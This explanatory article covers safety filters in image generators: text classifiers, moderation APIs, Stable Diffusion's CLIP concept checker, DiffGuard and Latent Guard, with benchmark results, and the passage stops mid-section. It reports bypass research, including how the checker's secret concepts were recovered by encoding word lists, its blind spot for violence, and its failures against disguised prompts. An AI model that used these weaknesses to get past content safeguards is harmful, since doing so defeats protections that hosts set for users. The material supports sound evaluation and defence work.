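# Text classifiers and concept filters in image generators: how they work and which are harder to bypass

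## Where do safety filters sit in an image generator?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Two well-known families are OpenAI's DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. These generators can also produce pictures that their makers or hosts do not want to provide, such as sexual, violent or hateful ones. A safety filter is a component outside the image model that decides whether to block a request or the resulting image.

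Filters differ in what they examine and how they assess it. A text classifier is a trained model that estimates the probability that a whole prompt is unsafe. A concept filter blocks anything too close to one of a fixed set of banned concepts. "Close" has an exact meaning that depends on how the generator turns words into numbers.

### From prompt to picture

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" as an example. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a tokenizer first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The code in Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* also pads short prompts to a standard length and cuts off the end of long ones.

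The tokens then go to a text encoder. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* identifies it as the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that Stable Diffusion uses unchanged. The encoder turns each token into a long list of numbers that also reflects the tokens before it, so the list for "horse" is partly shaped by the earlier word "astronaut". Such a list is called an embedding, and it represents a text or an image so that similar meanings have similar numbers. According to the same card, the generator takes the encoder's "non-pooled" output, which means it receives one list per token instead of a single summary of the prompt.

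The picture starts as random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. With the same prompt and settings, the same seed gives the same image, and a new seed gives a different one. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid, and the generator works on that grid. In Stable Diffusion, each side shrinks by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each (16,384 numbers).

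A network called a U-Net removes the noise step by step. Its training consisted of estimating the noise that the developers had mixed into real images. For a new picture it estimates the noise in the current grid, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats; the Calvin notebook uses 30 rounds. The prompt has its influence through an operation called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

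Q comes from the half-finished image, K and V come from the prompt's embedding, and d is the length of the lists that the operation compares. QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to each region of the image. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, which determine how much of each token's information each region receives.

In every round the network in fact makes two estimates, one with the prompt (ε_c) and one without it (ε_0). As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out, the program then exaggerates the difference between them:

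ε = ε_0 + α(ε_c − ε_0), with α greater than 1

The larger α is, the more strongly the prompt influences the picture; the notebook sets it to 7.5. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and the "classifier" has nothing to do with safety. After the last round, a decoder turns the grid into the pixels of the astronaut picture in a single pass. Later versions changed several parts (Stable Diffusion XL has two text encoders, and version 3 replaced the U-Net with a different kind of network), but the order of text, embedding, denoising and picture stayed the same.

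### Measuring closeness

CLIP also has an image encoder, which places images in the same space as the text encoder places texts. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* repeats the CLIP developers' explanation that the encoders learn to maximise the similarity of matching image-text pairs. The training is contrastive, so it also pushes mismatched pairs apart. After enough training, a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" have embeddings that lie near each other. For these comparisons, CLIP condenses each text and each image into a single list of numbers.

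The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the two-number embeddings u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, because only direction matters. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

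### Three places to block a request

A filter can check a prompt's words before the generator processes them. The simplest example is a keyword list, which blocks prompts containing listed words. A text classifier also starts from the words, but converts them into its own numerical representation before classifying them. Other filters act one step later, on the prompt's embedding, and block prompts whose embeddings are too close to that of a banned concept. All of these are prompt-side filters, and refusing a prompt at this stage uses almost no computation because denoising hasn't started.

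The last position is after the decoder, on the finished image. By then the host has run the whole computation, but the filter can check what the user would receive. This is useful because a prompt doesn't always reveal what the image will contain. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, collected 4,703 prompts from real users to test for inappropriate images and found that Stable Diffusion produced them even from prompts that seemed harmless. A filter that reads only the prompt is likely to miss such images.

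An image filter's result can also change with the seed. Rando and colleagues used different seeds to generate 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. None were meant to be explicit, but the filter blocked 8. A prompt filter with fixed weights always gives the same result for the same prompt, regardless of the seed. A host can combine filters at different positions, and DALL·E has long had one on prompts.

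*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) divides the filters a little differently, into text-based, image-based and text-image-based types. Yang and colleagues drew up this taxonomy themselves because they found no existing one. The text-based type includes keyword lists, checks for closeness to banned terms in embedding space, and trained classifiers. "Text-based filter" in that paper is therefore a much broader term than "text classifier", and a result for text-based filters as a group is weak evidence about any one kind.

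Some safeguards change what the model draws instead of blocking the image, so they are not filters. Zhang and colleagues call these internal safeguards. For example, Stability AI trains its models further to remove harmful concepts that its testers find, according to its annual integrity report. Schramowski's method steers generation away from inappropriate content without an external classifier.

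### Thresholds and error rates

Most text classifiers and concept filters compute a score and block anything that scores above a threshold. A text classifier's score is a probability between 0 and 1, while a concept filter's is a cosine similarity. These scales aren't comparable, so a concept filter with a threshold of 0.3 is not necessarily stricter than a text classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

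Filters can be compared by their block rate, the share of undisguised unsafe prompts they stop, and their false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they stop. A filter that blocks 184 of 200 unsafe prompts and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones has a block rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 3%. If its threshold is lowered, the filter still blocks everything it did before and may block more, so neither rate can fall. A designer who wants a higher block rate without more false positives therefore has to improve how the filter scores prompts rather than change the threshold.

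The acceptable false positive rate depends on how the filter is used. Schramowski left Stable Diffusion's built-in checker out of the evaluation because its false positive rate was too high for work on fine image edits, but considered it suitable for warning users and withholding questionable images. Neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate measures how well a filter resists deliberate attempts to bypass it. A filter can stop every plainly worded request in a test set and still let disguised ones through, so attack studies count bypasses separately.

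Most of those studies assume closed-box access (many papers call it "black-box"), in which the tester can observe a system's inputs and outputs but not its workings. In Yang and colleagues' version, the tester can send any prompt and receives either the image or a sign of refusal, such as a black picture, but cannot inspect the prompt's embedding or the model's internal state. Attempts are also limited, because hosted services often charge for each one. A tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell which of several filters caused it, so results on commercial services are harder to interpret than results on a system the researchers built themselves.

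### What came with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's default safety check is a concept filter that examines finished images and does not use the user's prompt, although the attack studies and Stability AI's own wording can suggest that it is a text classifier. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced "an AI-based Safety Classifier" included by default, but it also stated that this component removes outputs. Rando and colleagues found in the code that the program generates the image first, passes it through CLIP's image encoder, and discards it if the result is too close to any of 17 stored concepts. On Hugging Face, the platform that distributes the model, natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme* also describes the check as a comparison with hard-coded concepts after generation.

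Yang and colleagues classify this checker as text-image-based, which is also confusing. "Text" here refers to the banned concepts, whose stored embeddings came from words.

Stability AI released the model to researchers first and to the public 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the checker was added to the code only three days before the public release. The text classifiers in the studies, by contrast, were attached by researchers. Yang and colleagues, for instance, deployed several open-source filters on a Stable Diffusion model for their tests. This is a sound way to compare filters, but the results do not show how well the model that people downloaded in 2022 could withstand attack.

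People who run that downloaded model on their own computers don't need to bypass its filter, because they can remove it. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* explains that the company releases its models as open code together with their parameters. The launch statement invited users to adjust the filter's settings, and the trade outlet ActuIA reported that users can switch it off. The launch statement describes the default checker as removing outputs that the user may not desire. It is useful for people who would rather not see certain images, but it can't stop someone who wants them.

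Resistance to bypassing therefore matters mainly for hosted services, where the provider runs the code and the user sees only a text box. DALL·E is one such service, as are websites that offer Stable Diffusion, among which Zhang and colleagues name DreamStudio and ClipDrop. CompVis leaves additional safety measures to such providers, warning in its model card that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". The blogger tuananhbui89 similarly recommends changing the model itself for open releases and adding measures such as filters after training for closed ones.

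In tests on Stable Diffusion, researchers found a trained text classifier harder to bypass and called it "conservative". The result seems to give providers clear guidance on choosing a filter, but it is unclear whether the difference comes from the classifier's readiness to block doubtful prompts, which also blocks more harmless ones, from its design, or from the attacks the researchers happened to use.

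## How does a text classifier judge a prompt?

The simplest prompt-side filter is a keyword list, which needs no training. Yang and colleagues tested one called "text-match", along with a filter that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word.

A keyword list only matches strings of letters. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) mentions unconfirmed suggestions that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, blocks words such as "blood" and "breast". A list with those two words would block requests for a blood orange or a grilled chicken breast, and would allow a gory scene described without either word.

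Lists can still do well against plainly worded prompts. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories, from pornography to company logos. Existing keyword lists covered too few of these risks, so the researchers wrote their own. Without a filter, an early version of Stable Diffusion produced a risky image for 79% of the prompts, averaged over the categories. The new list cut this to 12%, and the text classifier that most studies use cut it to 25%. (The paper prints 17% for the classifier, but its category figures average 25%.) The list had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues wrote it for the categories in their benchmark. They also didn't report how many harmless prompts each filter blocked, which matters because a list that blocked every prompt would have scored a perfect 0%.

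### From tokens to a probability

The classifier in that comparison is a free model from Hugging Face. Its developer, michellejieli, describes it as a detector of "not safe for work" text in *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*. This model card has DistilRoBERTa in its title but DistilBERT, a different model, in its text. The classifier's size shows that it is DistilBERT. Yang and colleagues report 66,955,010 parameters, exactly the number in a standard DistilBERT (66,362,880) plus the layers that turn it into a two-class classifier (592,130). DistilRoBERTa has about 82 million.

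DistilBERT is a compact language model that researchers at Hugging Face trained to imitate Google's larger BERT. It learned general patterns of English by filling in hidden words in ordinary text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples, in this case posts marked safe or unsafe.

The classifier first converts the prompt to lower case and splits it into tokens, as Stable Diffusion does, but with its own vocabulary of 30,522 entries. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into fragments, so the classifier can process a word that nobody thought to put on a blocklist. It then converts each token into a list of 768 numbers.

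These lists pass through six layers of attention. The operation is the same one that connects the prompt to the picture in Stable Diffusion, except that Q, K and V all come from the prompt. Each token draws information from every other token, including later ones, whereas tokens in CLIP's text encoder draw only on earlier ones. In "grilled chicken breast", "chicken" therefore changes the numbers for "breast". The classifier can use this to tell a recipe from pornography, but will do so only if its training rewarded the distinction.

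The program also puts a marker at the start of every text. The marker has no meaning of its own, but it takes part in the attention, and after the last layer its 768 numbers serve as a summary of the whole prompt. Two small layers turn this summary into two output scores, z_u for unsafe and z_s for safe. A softmax converts them into a probability:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_u) / (e^(z_u) + e^(z_s))

Suppose a prompt receives output scores of 1.2 for unsafe and −0.3 for safe. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^(−0.3) is about 0.74, the probability that the prompt is unsafe is 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.74), or 0.82. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so it is the same whenever the unsafe score is 1.5 higher than the safe score. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, so it would block this prompt and any other whose unsafe score is higher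 than its safe score.

The classifier uses its 67 million parameters, not a list of forbidden topics, to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The labelled examples used in training determine where the boundary falls.

### What Reddit posts teach it

According to its model card, the classifier was trained on 14,317 Reddit posts to find text "considered inappropriate and unprofessional". The card's sample input is a sarcastic remark about someone humiliating themselves in public, which the model rates unsafe with a probability of 0.9989. The remark is insulting but not sexual or violent, and it would be harmless as an image prompt. The card gives no breakdown of the posts by topic, no information about who labelled them and no accuracy figure. For a sister model with the same stated purpose, michellejieli does name the data source, which is a published dataset of abusive posts.

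"Not safe for work" usually suggests nudity, so the classifier might handle sexual wording better than violence. The card doesn't support this, and the tests disagree about it. In their *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of prompts that produced a risky image with and without the classifier. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportion of dangerous prompts that got past the classifier: about 1% for explicit pornography, 13% for weapons and conflict, and 39% for bloody content.

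*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), which introduces a competing filter, reports the opposite order. It tested the classifier on 100 of Schramowski's real-user prompts for sexual content and 100 for violence, each set mixed with 100 harmless captions. The classifier labelled 57.0% of the sexual set and 64.5% of the violent set correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is 15 texts out of 200 and could be chance. Many of Schramowski's prompts also sound harmless, unlike those in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. The classifier probably does detect sexual content better than violence when a prompt states it outright, but only one benchmark supports this.

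A forum post can be unsafe because it insults its reader, while an image prompt is unsafe because of what it depicts. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, flags only 1.5% of Schramowski's prompts. *Seeing It Before It Happens* compared the DistilBERT classifier and three commercial moderation services on unsafe text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive language, and Lexica, a gallery of image prompts.

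| Filter | Accuracy on 4chan text | Accuracy on Lexica prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 95.0% | 52.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 94.7% | 53.5% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 76.9% | 51.5% |

All four did little better than guessing on the image prompts, so Reddit can't be the whole explanation. Filters for what people write to one another generally seem to have trouble with descriptions of scenes. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the Lexica prompts were collected by searching for 66 unsafe keywords, and some of those prompts may be harmless. Labels on prompts are also uncertain in general. According to *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), existing datasets typically label only the text, although the safety of the image can vary with the model and the seed.

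A prompt's dialect can also change the classifier's judgment. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 risky prompts in five English dialects. The classifier blocked 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The probability it assigned to a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69. Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain this, because random typing errors moved the false positive rate by less than half a percentage point on average. Indian English made almost no difference, and Jamaican English lowered the rate. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, so the size of these effects may differ for real users.

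Kim and colleagues traced the problem to the training data by fine-tuning DistilBERT. When they used only standard English, false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, with large variation between training runs. When they used equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap disappeared and accuracy exceeded 99.9% even for the worst group. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify image prompts when trained on them, though the accuracy figure probably overstates its ability. The harmless prompts began as photo captions and the risky ones came from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, so differences in style may have helped the model tell them apart.

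### Moderation services

A moderation service is a classifier that a provider runs for its customers, who send text and receive a verdict or scores. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a separate score for each of several kinds of harm. A customer can therefore be strict about sexual content and more lenient about violence, which a classifier with a single "unsafe" class doesn't allow.

The API blocks far fewer prompts than the DistilBERT classifier. On Kim and colleagues' prompts in standard English, it blocked 30.0% of the risky ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones, while the classifier blocked 71.6% and 15.6%. Of the 2,216 risky prompts, 400 concerned logos and cartoon characters, a copyright matter that neither filter was built to detect. Even if the API missed all 400, it would have blocked less than 37% of the rest.

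On Schramowski's prompts, the API was better than the DistilBERT classifier at ranking unsafe prompts above harmless ones, although their accuracies were almost the same (57.5% and 58.8%). *Seeing It Before It Happens* measures this ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC was 88.9% for the API and 58.7% for the classifier. The API's accuracy was low because its cut-off is too high for this material, even though it puts prompts in roughly the right order. To catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, a host would have to accept wrongly flagging 44.5% of the harmless ones with the API and 90.7% with the classifier. Not all commercial services rank prompts this well, as Azure's AUROC on the same prompts was 53.4%.

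### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge prompts without special training if it receives suitable instructions. Kim and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, to rate the image that a prompt would produce from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful) and to disregard grammar, dialect and style. In principle, these instructions address the weakness of classifiers trained on forum posts. The model gave the risky prompts in standard English an average rating of 2.64 and the harmless ones 1.01.

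Kim and colleagues used these ratings only to check their translations, so they didn't report a block rate or a false positive rate. To block prompts, a host would still have to choose a cut-off. The average rating was 2.64, so a filter that blocked prompts rated 3 ("moderately harmful") or higher would let some of the risky ones through.

Instructions are easier to change than training data. Zhang and colleagues note that trained classifiers perform poorly on kinds of risk that weren't in their training data, and that a fixed filter is hard to adapt when a host's policy changes. Newer image filters avoid retraining by using language models that also accept images, but these models need a carefully written policy.

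El Khader and colleagues tested a much smaller model. Its developers had trained it on 763,913 pairs of sentences to decide whether the second follows from the first. The filter pairs the prompt with a statement about an unsafe topic and flags the prompt if the model's confidence that the statement follows is high enough. The threshold was 0.95 for normal use and 0.8 for uses where missing an unsafe prompt would be serious. On 600 prompts, a third of them unsafe, the lower threshold raised the share of unsafe prompts caught from 96% to 98% and reduced the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe from 96% to 95%. This was probably an easy test, because another language model had written the harmless prompts about subjects such as a cosy evening of board games.

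### DiffGuard

DiffGuard, the main proposal of El Khader and colleagues, uses the same design as the DistilBERT classifier but different training data. It comes in three sizes, with 67 million parameters (DistilBERT), 82 million (DistilRoBERTa) and 125 million (RoBERTa). They trained it on about 250,000 texts, about 40% of them unsafe. The safe texts include image captions and prompts for DALL·E. The unsafe ones are captions about nudity, abusive Wikipedia comments, descriptions of nudity and violence from a film website's guide for parents, and titles of gore videos. The training data therefore covers violence, but the DALL·E prompts were all safe, so the model could have learned to treat the typical style of an image prompt as a sign of safety.

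Training reduces the following loss, where y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, and ŷ is the model's estimated probability that the text is unsafe:

Loss = −Σ [w_safe (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) + w_unsafe y log ŷ]

Each weight w is 1 minus that group's share of the data. With 60% safe texts, the weights are 0.4 for safe texts and 0.6 for unsafe ones, which stops the larger group from dominating. El Khader and colleagues also gave missed unsafe prompts more weight (0.7) than false alarms (0.3) in the measure they wanted to optimise.

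The DiffGuard paper compares the middle-sized version of its classifier with Stable Diffusion's built-in check on a collection of 4chan texts, Lexica prompts, template prompts and ordinary captions. DiffGuard caught 95% of the unsafe items, while the built-in check caught 52%. Of the items DiffGuard flagged, 94% were actually unsafe, compared with 59% for the built-in check. Overall accuracy was 92% for DiffGuard and 75% for the built-in check, although a second table in the paper gives DiffGuard 94%.

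The gap is large, but the comparison is uneven. The built-in check reads images, while DiffGuard reads prompts. El Khader and colleagues also took the figures for the check from an earlier study by Qu and colleagues. And because the check looks only for sexual content, the violent and hateful material it misses counts against it. The result shows that a classifier with broader training data covers more kinds of unsafe request, but it doesn't show that reading the prompt is better than reading the image.

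DiffGuard is also sensitive to details unrelated to safety. On the same collection, the middle-sized version wrongly flagged 24.5% of the safe prompts as written. When a program first converted the prompts to lower case and removed items such as punctuation and numbers, DiffGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe prompts, but the share of unsafe prompts it missed rose from 3.2% to 6.1%.

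## How does a concept filter decide?

A concept filter, unlike a text classifier, works from a list of banned concepts. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker compares the finished image with 17 fixed concepts, using CLIP exactly as OpenAI released it. Latent Guard, a research filter from 2024, compares the prompt with a list that the host can edit, and it measures closeness in a space that its developers trained for this purpose. The two designs have different weaknesses, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

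### The rule in Stable Diffusion's checker

After the decoder has produced a picture, the program adjusts the pixel values to match CLIP's training images and passes the result to CLIP's image encoder, which condenses it into 768 numbers. The program then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the 17 stored ones. The stored embeddings came from short phrases that the developers ran through CLIP's text encoder. The rule, as Rando and colleagues worked it out from the code, is:

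block the image if cos(v, c_i) > t_i for at least one i from 1 to 17

Here v is the image's embedding, c_i is a stored concept and t_i is that concept's threshold. One match is enough to trigger the filter, however far the image is from the other 16 concepts. The thresholds, which natolambert describes as hand-engineered, run from 0.18 to 0.22. They can be far below the maximum of 1 because CLIP's training only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. Even a good caption usually has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its picture.

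Three further "special care" concepts make the filter stricter. In tuananhbui89's copy of the code, the program calculates a score for each of the 17 concepts:

score_i = cos(v, c_i) − t_i + a

The adjustment a is normally 0, but it becomes 0.01 if the image is too close to any special care concept. The program rounds the scores to three decimals and blocks the image if any of them is above zero. A special care match doesn't block an image by itself, but it lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, a noticeable change because they all lie within 0.04 of one another. The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' paper reverses this condition, but their main text agrees with the code. A copy of a 2023 version, also from tuananhbui89, has the same number of concepts and the same adjustment.

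A host can make the whole checker stricter by raising one number, the starting value of `a`. According to a comment in the code, this may also block more harmless images. When the checker blocks an image, the program returns a black picture and a message suggesting another prompt or seed.

The following example uses three of the real thresholds and invented cosines. The scores for the other 14 concepts are all below zero.

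| Image | "sexual" (threshold 0.18) | "nude" (threshold 0.19) | "explicit content" (threshold 0.19) | a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0 | Blocked |
| Bloody battlefield | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 | Passes |
| Family on a beach | 0.14 | 0.185 | 0.13 | 0.01 | Blocked |

The nude figure exceeds the threshold for "nude" by 0.04. The beach picture would normally pass, but it contains children and matches a special care concept, which raises its score for "nude" to 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005 and produces a false positive.

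The battlefield's highest score is 0.15 − 0.19 = −0.04, so the picture passes. Its cosine with the word "gore" might be 0.28, but the program has no stored embedding for "gore", so it never makes that comparison. Lowering every threshold by 0.05 would block the battlefield, but it would also block the beach picture and many others like it, even without the special care adjustment.

### What the stored concepts were

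The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the phrases they encode. According to natolambert's text for the model card, this was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit language.

The concepts didn't stay secret for long, because anyone can run CLIP's text encoder. Rando and colleagues ran it on the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of offensive words, names of body parts and names of large Reddit forums. If the resulting embedding had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored one, they had found the phrase. One pass took about a minute on a graphics processor that costs less than a dollar to rent. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and made close guesses for the other two. They later learned of a list, in a repository of the AI organisation LAION, that confirmed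 the matches and included the two missing phrases.

All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and many are near-synonyms, such as "nude" and "naked". The special care concepts all describe children. The checker therefore has no concept for violence, and when Rando and colleagues generated violent and gory images, it blocked none of them, even when the victims were children. The special care rule didn't help because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. The checker also didn't restrict realistic pictures of public figures.

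The filter also makes mistakes about sexual content. Rando and colleagues found that several simple requests for explicit images got past it, one of them about half the time. They attribute this to the filter using a single embedding for the whole picture, which may not be close to any stored concept even when part of the picture is explicit. They suggest checking parts of the image separately or fine-tuning CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

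Harmless images can also be too close to a concept. CLIP placed the swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump near "nsfw", and some also near "uncensored" and "18+". When Rando and colleagues replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penélope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman", the checker blocked none of the images. Some abstract pictures matched both "nude" and a special care concept. CLIP learned its associations from pictures and captions on the web, and the checker applies them without any training on which ones matter for safety.

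Closeness is also a coarse measure of meaning. For one of the two concepts that Rando and colleagues had to guess, their best candidate was "naked person", which had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the stored embedding. The actual phrase specified a child, which is an important difference for a safety filter, but CLIP places the two phrases close together.

The developers published no error rates that would reveal these problems. In CompVis' model card for the checker, the entries for training data, evaluation and results all read "More information needed". Hugging Face's standard program for the newer Stable Diffusion XL comes without the checker, although users can add it, according to a reply in *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on the company's forum.

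### Agreement with human judgment

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of how well the checker recognises unsafe images. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then discussed their disagreements. Their original labels were fairly consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

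Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images. A classifier that Qu and colleagues trained on several kinds of unsafe image agreed on 73.5%. OpenAI's Moderation API, which accepts images as well as text, agreed on 89.2%. With 400 images, the margin of error for the checker is about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the 30-point gap between the checker and the Moderation API.

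As in the DiffGuard comparison, the missing concepts probably explain much of the checker's low score, because Leng and colleagues counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe as well as sexual ones. The single percentage combines these omissions with mistakes about nudity, and missed images with false alarms. It also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe images. If 60% of the sample was safe, a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 60%, slightly more than the checker did.

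The figure therefore mainly reflects which kinds of content the checker covers. Its limited coverage is a problem for a host that wants to use it to block all five kinds, but that doesn't show that comparing embeddings is a bad method in general.

### How Latent Guard reads a prompt

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep the main advantage of a keyword list, which is that a host can add an entry at any time. The paper's example is the name of a newly elected US president, which a text classifier couldn't reliably block without retraining. Because keyword lists miss rewordings, Latent Guard looks for its entries in the prompt's embedding instead of the text itself.

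The filter uses the image generator's own text encoder. In Liu and colleagues' tests this was CLIP, which Stable Diffusion already runs on the prompt. They added a layer with 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the encoder, and trained only that layer.

The layer processes the prompt together with one banned concept at a time. It uses the same attention operation as the image generator, but Q comes from the concept, while K and V come from the prompt. The resulting attention weights determine how much each word of the prompt contributes to the output, h_p. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered". Good weights might be 0.85 for "murdered" and 0.05 for each of the other three words, so that h_p mostly represents "murdered". With a different concept, the same prompt would have different weights and therefore a different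 h_p. In a plain embedding of the whole prompt, by contrast, the harmless words affect the comparison with every concept. The layer performs this operation 16 times in parallel, with separate weights, and combines the results.

The concept gets its own embedding, h_c, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the host can compute it once and store it. The filter then measures the distance between the two:

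D = 1 − cos(h_c, h_p)

Latent Guard blocks the prompt if D is below a threshold γ for at least one concept on the list. Stable Diffusion's checker also needs only one match, but Latent Guard uses the same threshold for every concept. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about one millisecond. With 3,000 concepts, it took 35 milliseconds in the slowest setting, still far less than the seconds needed to generate an image.

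### Training the layer

The training data came from a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. For each banned concept, the model wrote prompts that contained it, then rewrote each one, changing only the harmful part. For example, "a man gets murdered" could become "a man gets kissed". The two prompts are otherwise almost identical, so the layer can only tell them apart by the banned concept.

Training was contrastive, like CLIP's. It pulls each concept's embedding towards a prompt that contains the concept and pushes it away from other prompts. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is

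Loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the concept's similarity to the matching prompt, each s⁻ is its similarity to a prompt that doesn't match, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest wrong prompts count. The loss falls when s⁺ rises or any s⁻ falls. Liu and colleagues trained on 64 concepts at a time, which gave each concept one matching prompt and 127 others: the 63 unsafe prompts for the other concepts and all 64 safe rewrites. Training took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

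The full CoPro dataset has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained the filter on 65,056 of these prompts, half of them safe, covering 578 concepts. They kept the other 145 concepts to test how the filter handles concepts newly added to its list.

### Liu and colleagues' results

The tests used three versions of the unsafe prompts. The explicit version named the banned concept, the synonym version expressed it in other words, and the adversarial version disguised it with an automated attack on the text encoder. Half the prompts in each test were safe, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

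Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four other filters. The first was a keyword list of the same concepts. The next two, CLIPScore and BERTScore, use existing language encoders, without extra training, to measure how close a prompt is to those concepts. The last was a seven-billion-parameter language model that was instructed to classify each prompt and didn't use the list. The table gives the accuracy for the 578 concepts in the training data.

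| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| CLIPScore | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| BERTScore | 63.2% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

CLIPScore works roughly as Stable Diffusion's rule would if it compared prompts, rather than images, with the banned concepts. It did poorly even when the prompt named the concept, and no better than guessing on disguised prompts. Closeness in CLIP's original space is evidently a weak guide to whether a prompt contains a banned concept, and most of Latent Guard's accuracy comes from the layer that Liu and colleagues trained.

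Two further experiments show which parts of the design matter. Removing the safe rewrites lowered Latent Guard's AUROC from 91.4% to 60.7% on synonyms and from 90.8% to 58.7% on adversarial prompts, but only from 98.5% to 92.2% on explicit ones. The rewrites seem to make the layer respond to meaning rather than to familiar words. Replacing the attention with a simpler network made little difference on explicit prompts but lowered the adversarial AUROC to 81.8%.

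The language model did better than Latent Guard on adversarial prompts. It also did better on these than on explicit prompts, even though adversarial prompts are designed to evade detection. Text from automated attacks often looks unnatural, which may have led the model to flag it. The model took 0.38 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard.

On the 145 new concepts, Latent Guard's accuracy was 86.7%, 82.4% and 81.9%, almost the same as on the concepts it was trained on. The keyword list scored slightly higher on explicit prompts, at 89.5%, but only about 50% on the other two tests. This is good evidence that a host can add a concept to Latent Guard without retraining it. But the same language model wrote all these prompts, so the new concepts appeared in a familiar style.

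Latent Guard was less accurate on prompts from other sources, scoring 79.4% on Qu and colleagues' collection and 70.1% on Schramowski's real-user prompts mixed with harmless captions, though it still did better than the other four filters on both. Liu and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each of these datasets, which a host facing unknown prompts couldn't do. Kim and colleagues later tested the filter independently at its default threshold, using prompts in standard English, and it blocked 37.3% of risky prompts and 3.8% of harmless ones. The default is 9.0131, but a cosine can't exceed 1, so the released program must scale its scores differently from the formula in the paper. The low block rate is partly due to the logos and cartoon characters among the risky prompts, but even without those it couldn't have exceeded 46%.

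### How much depends on the list

Liu and colleagues also tested shorter lists, made by removing concepts at random.

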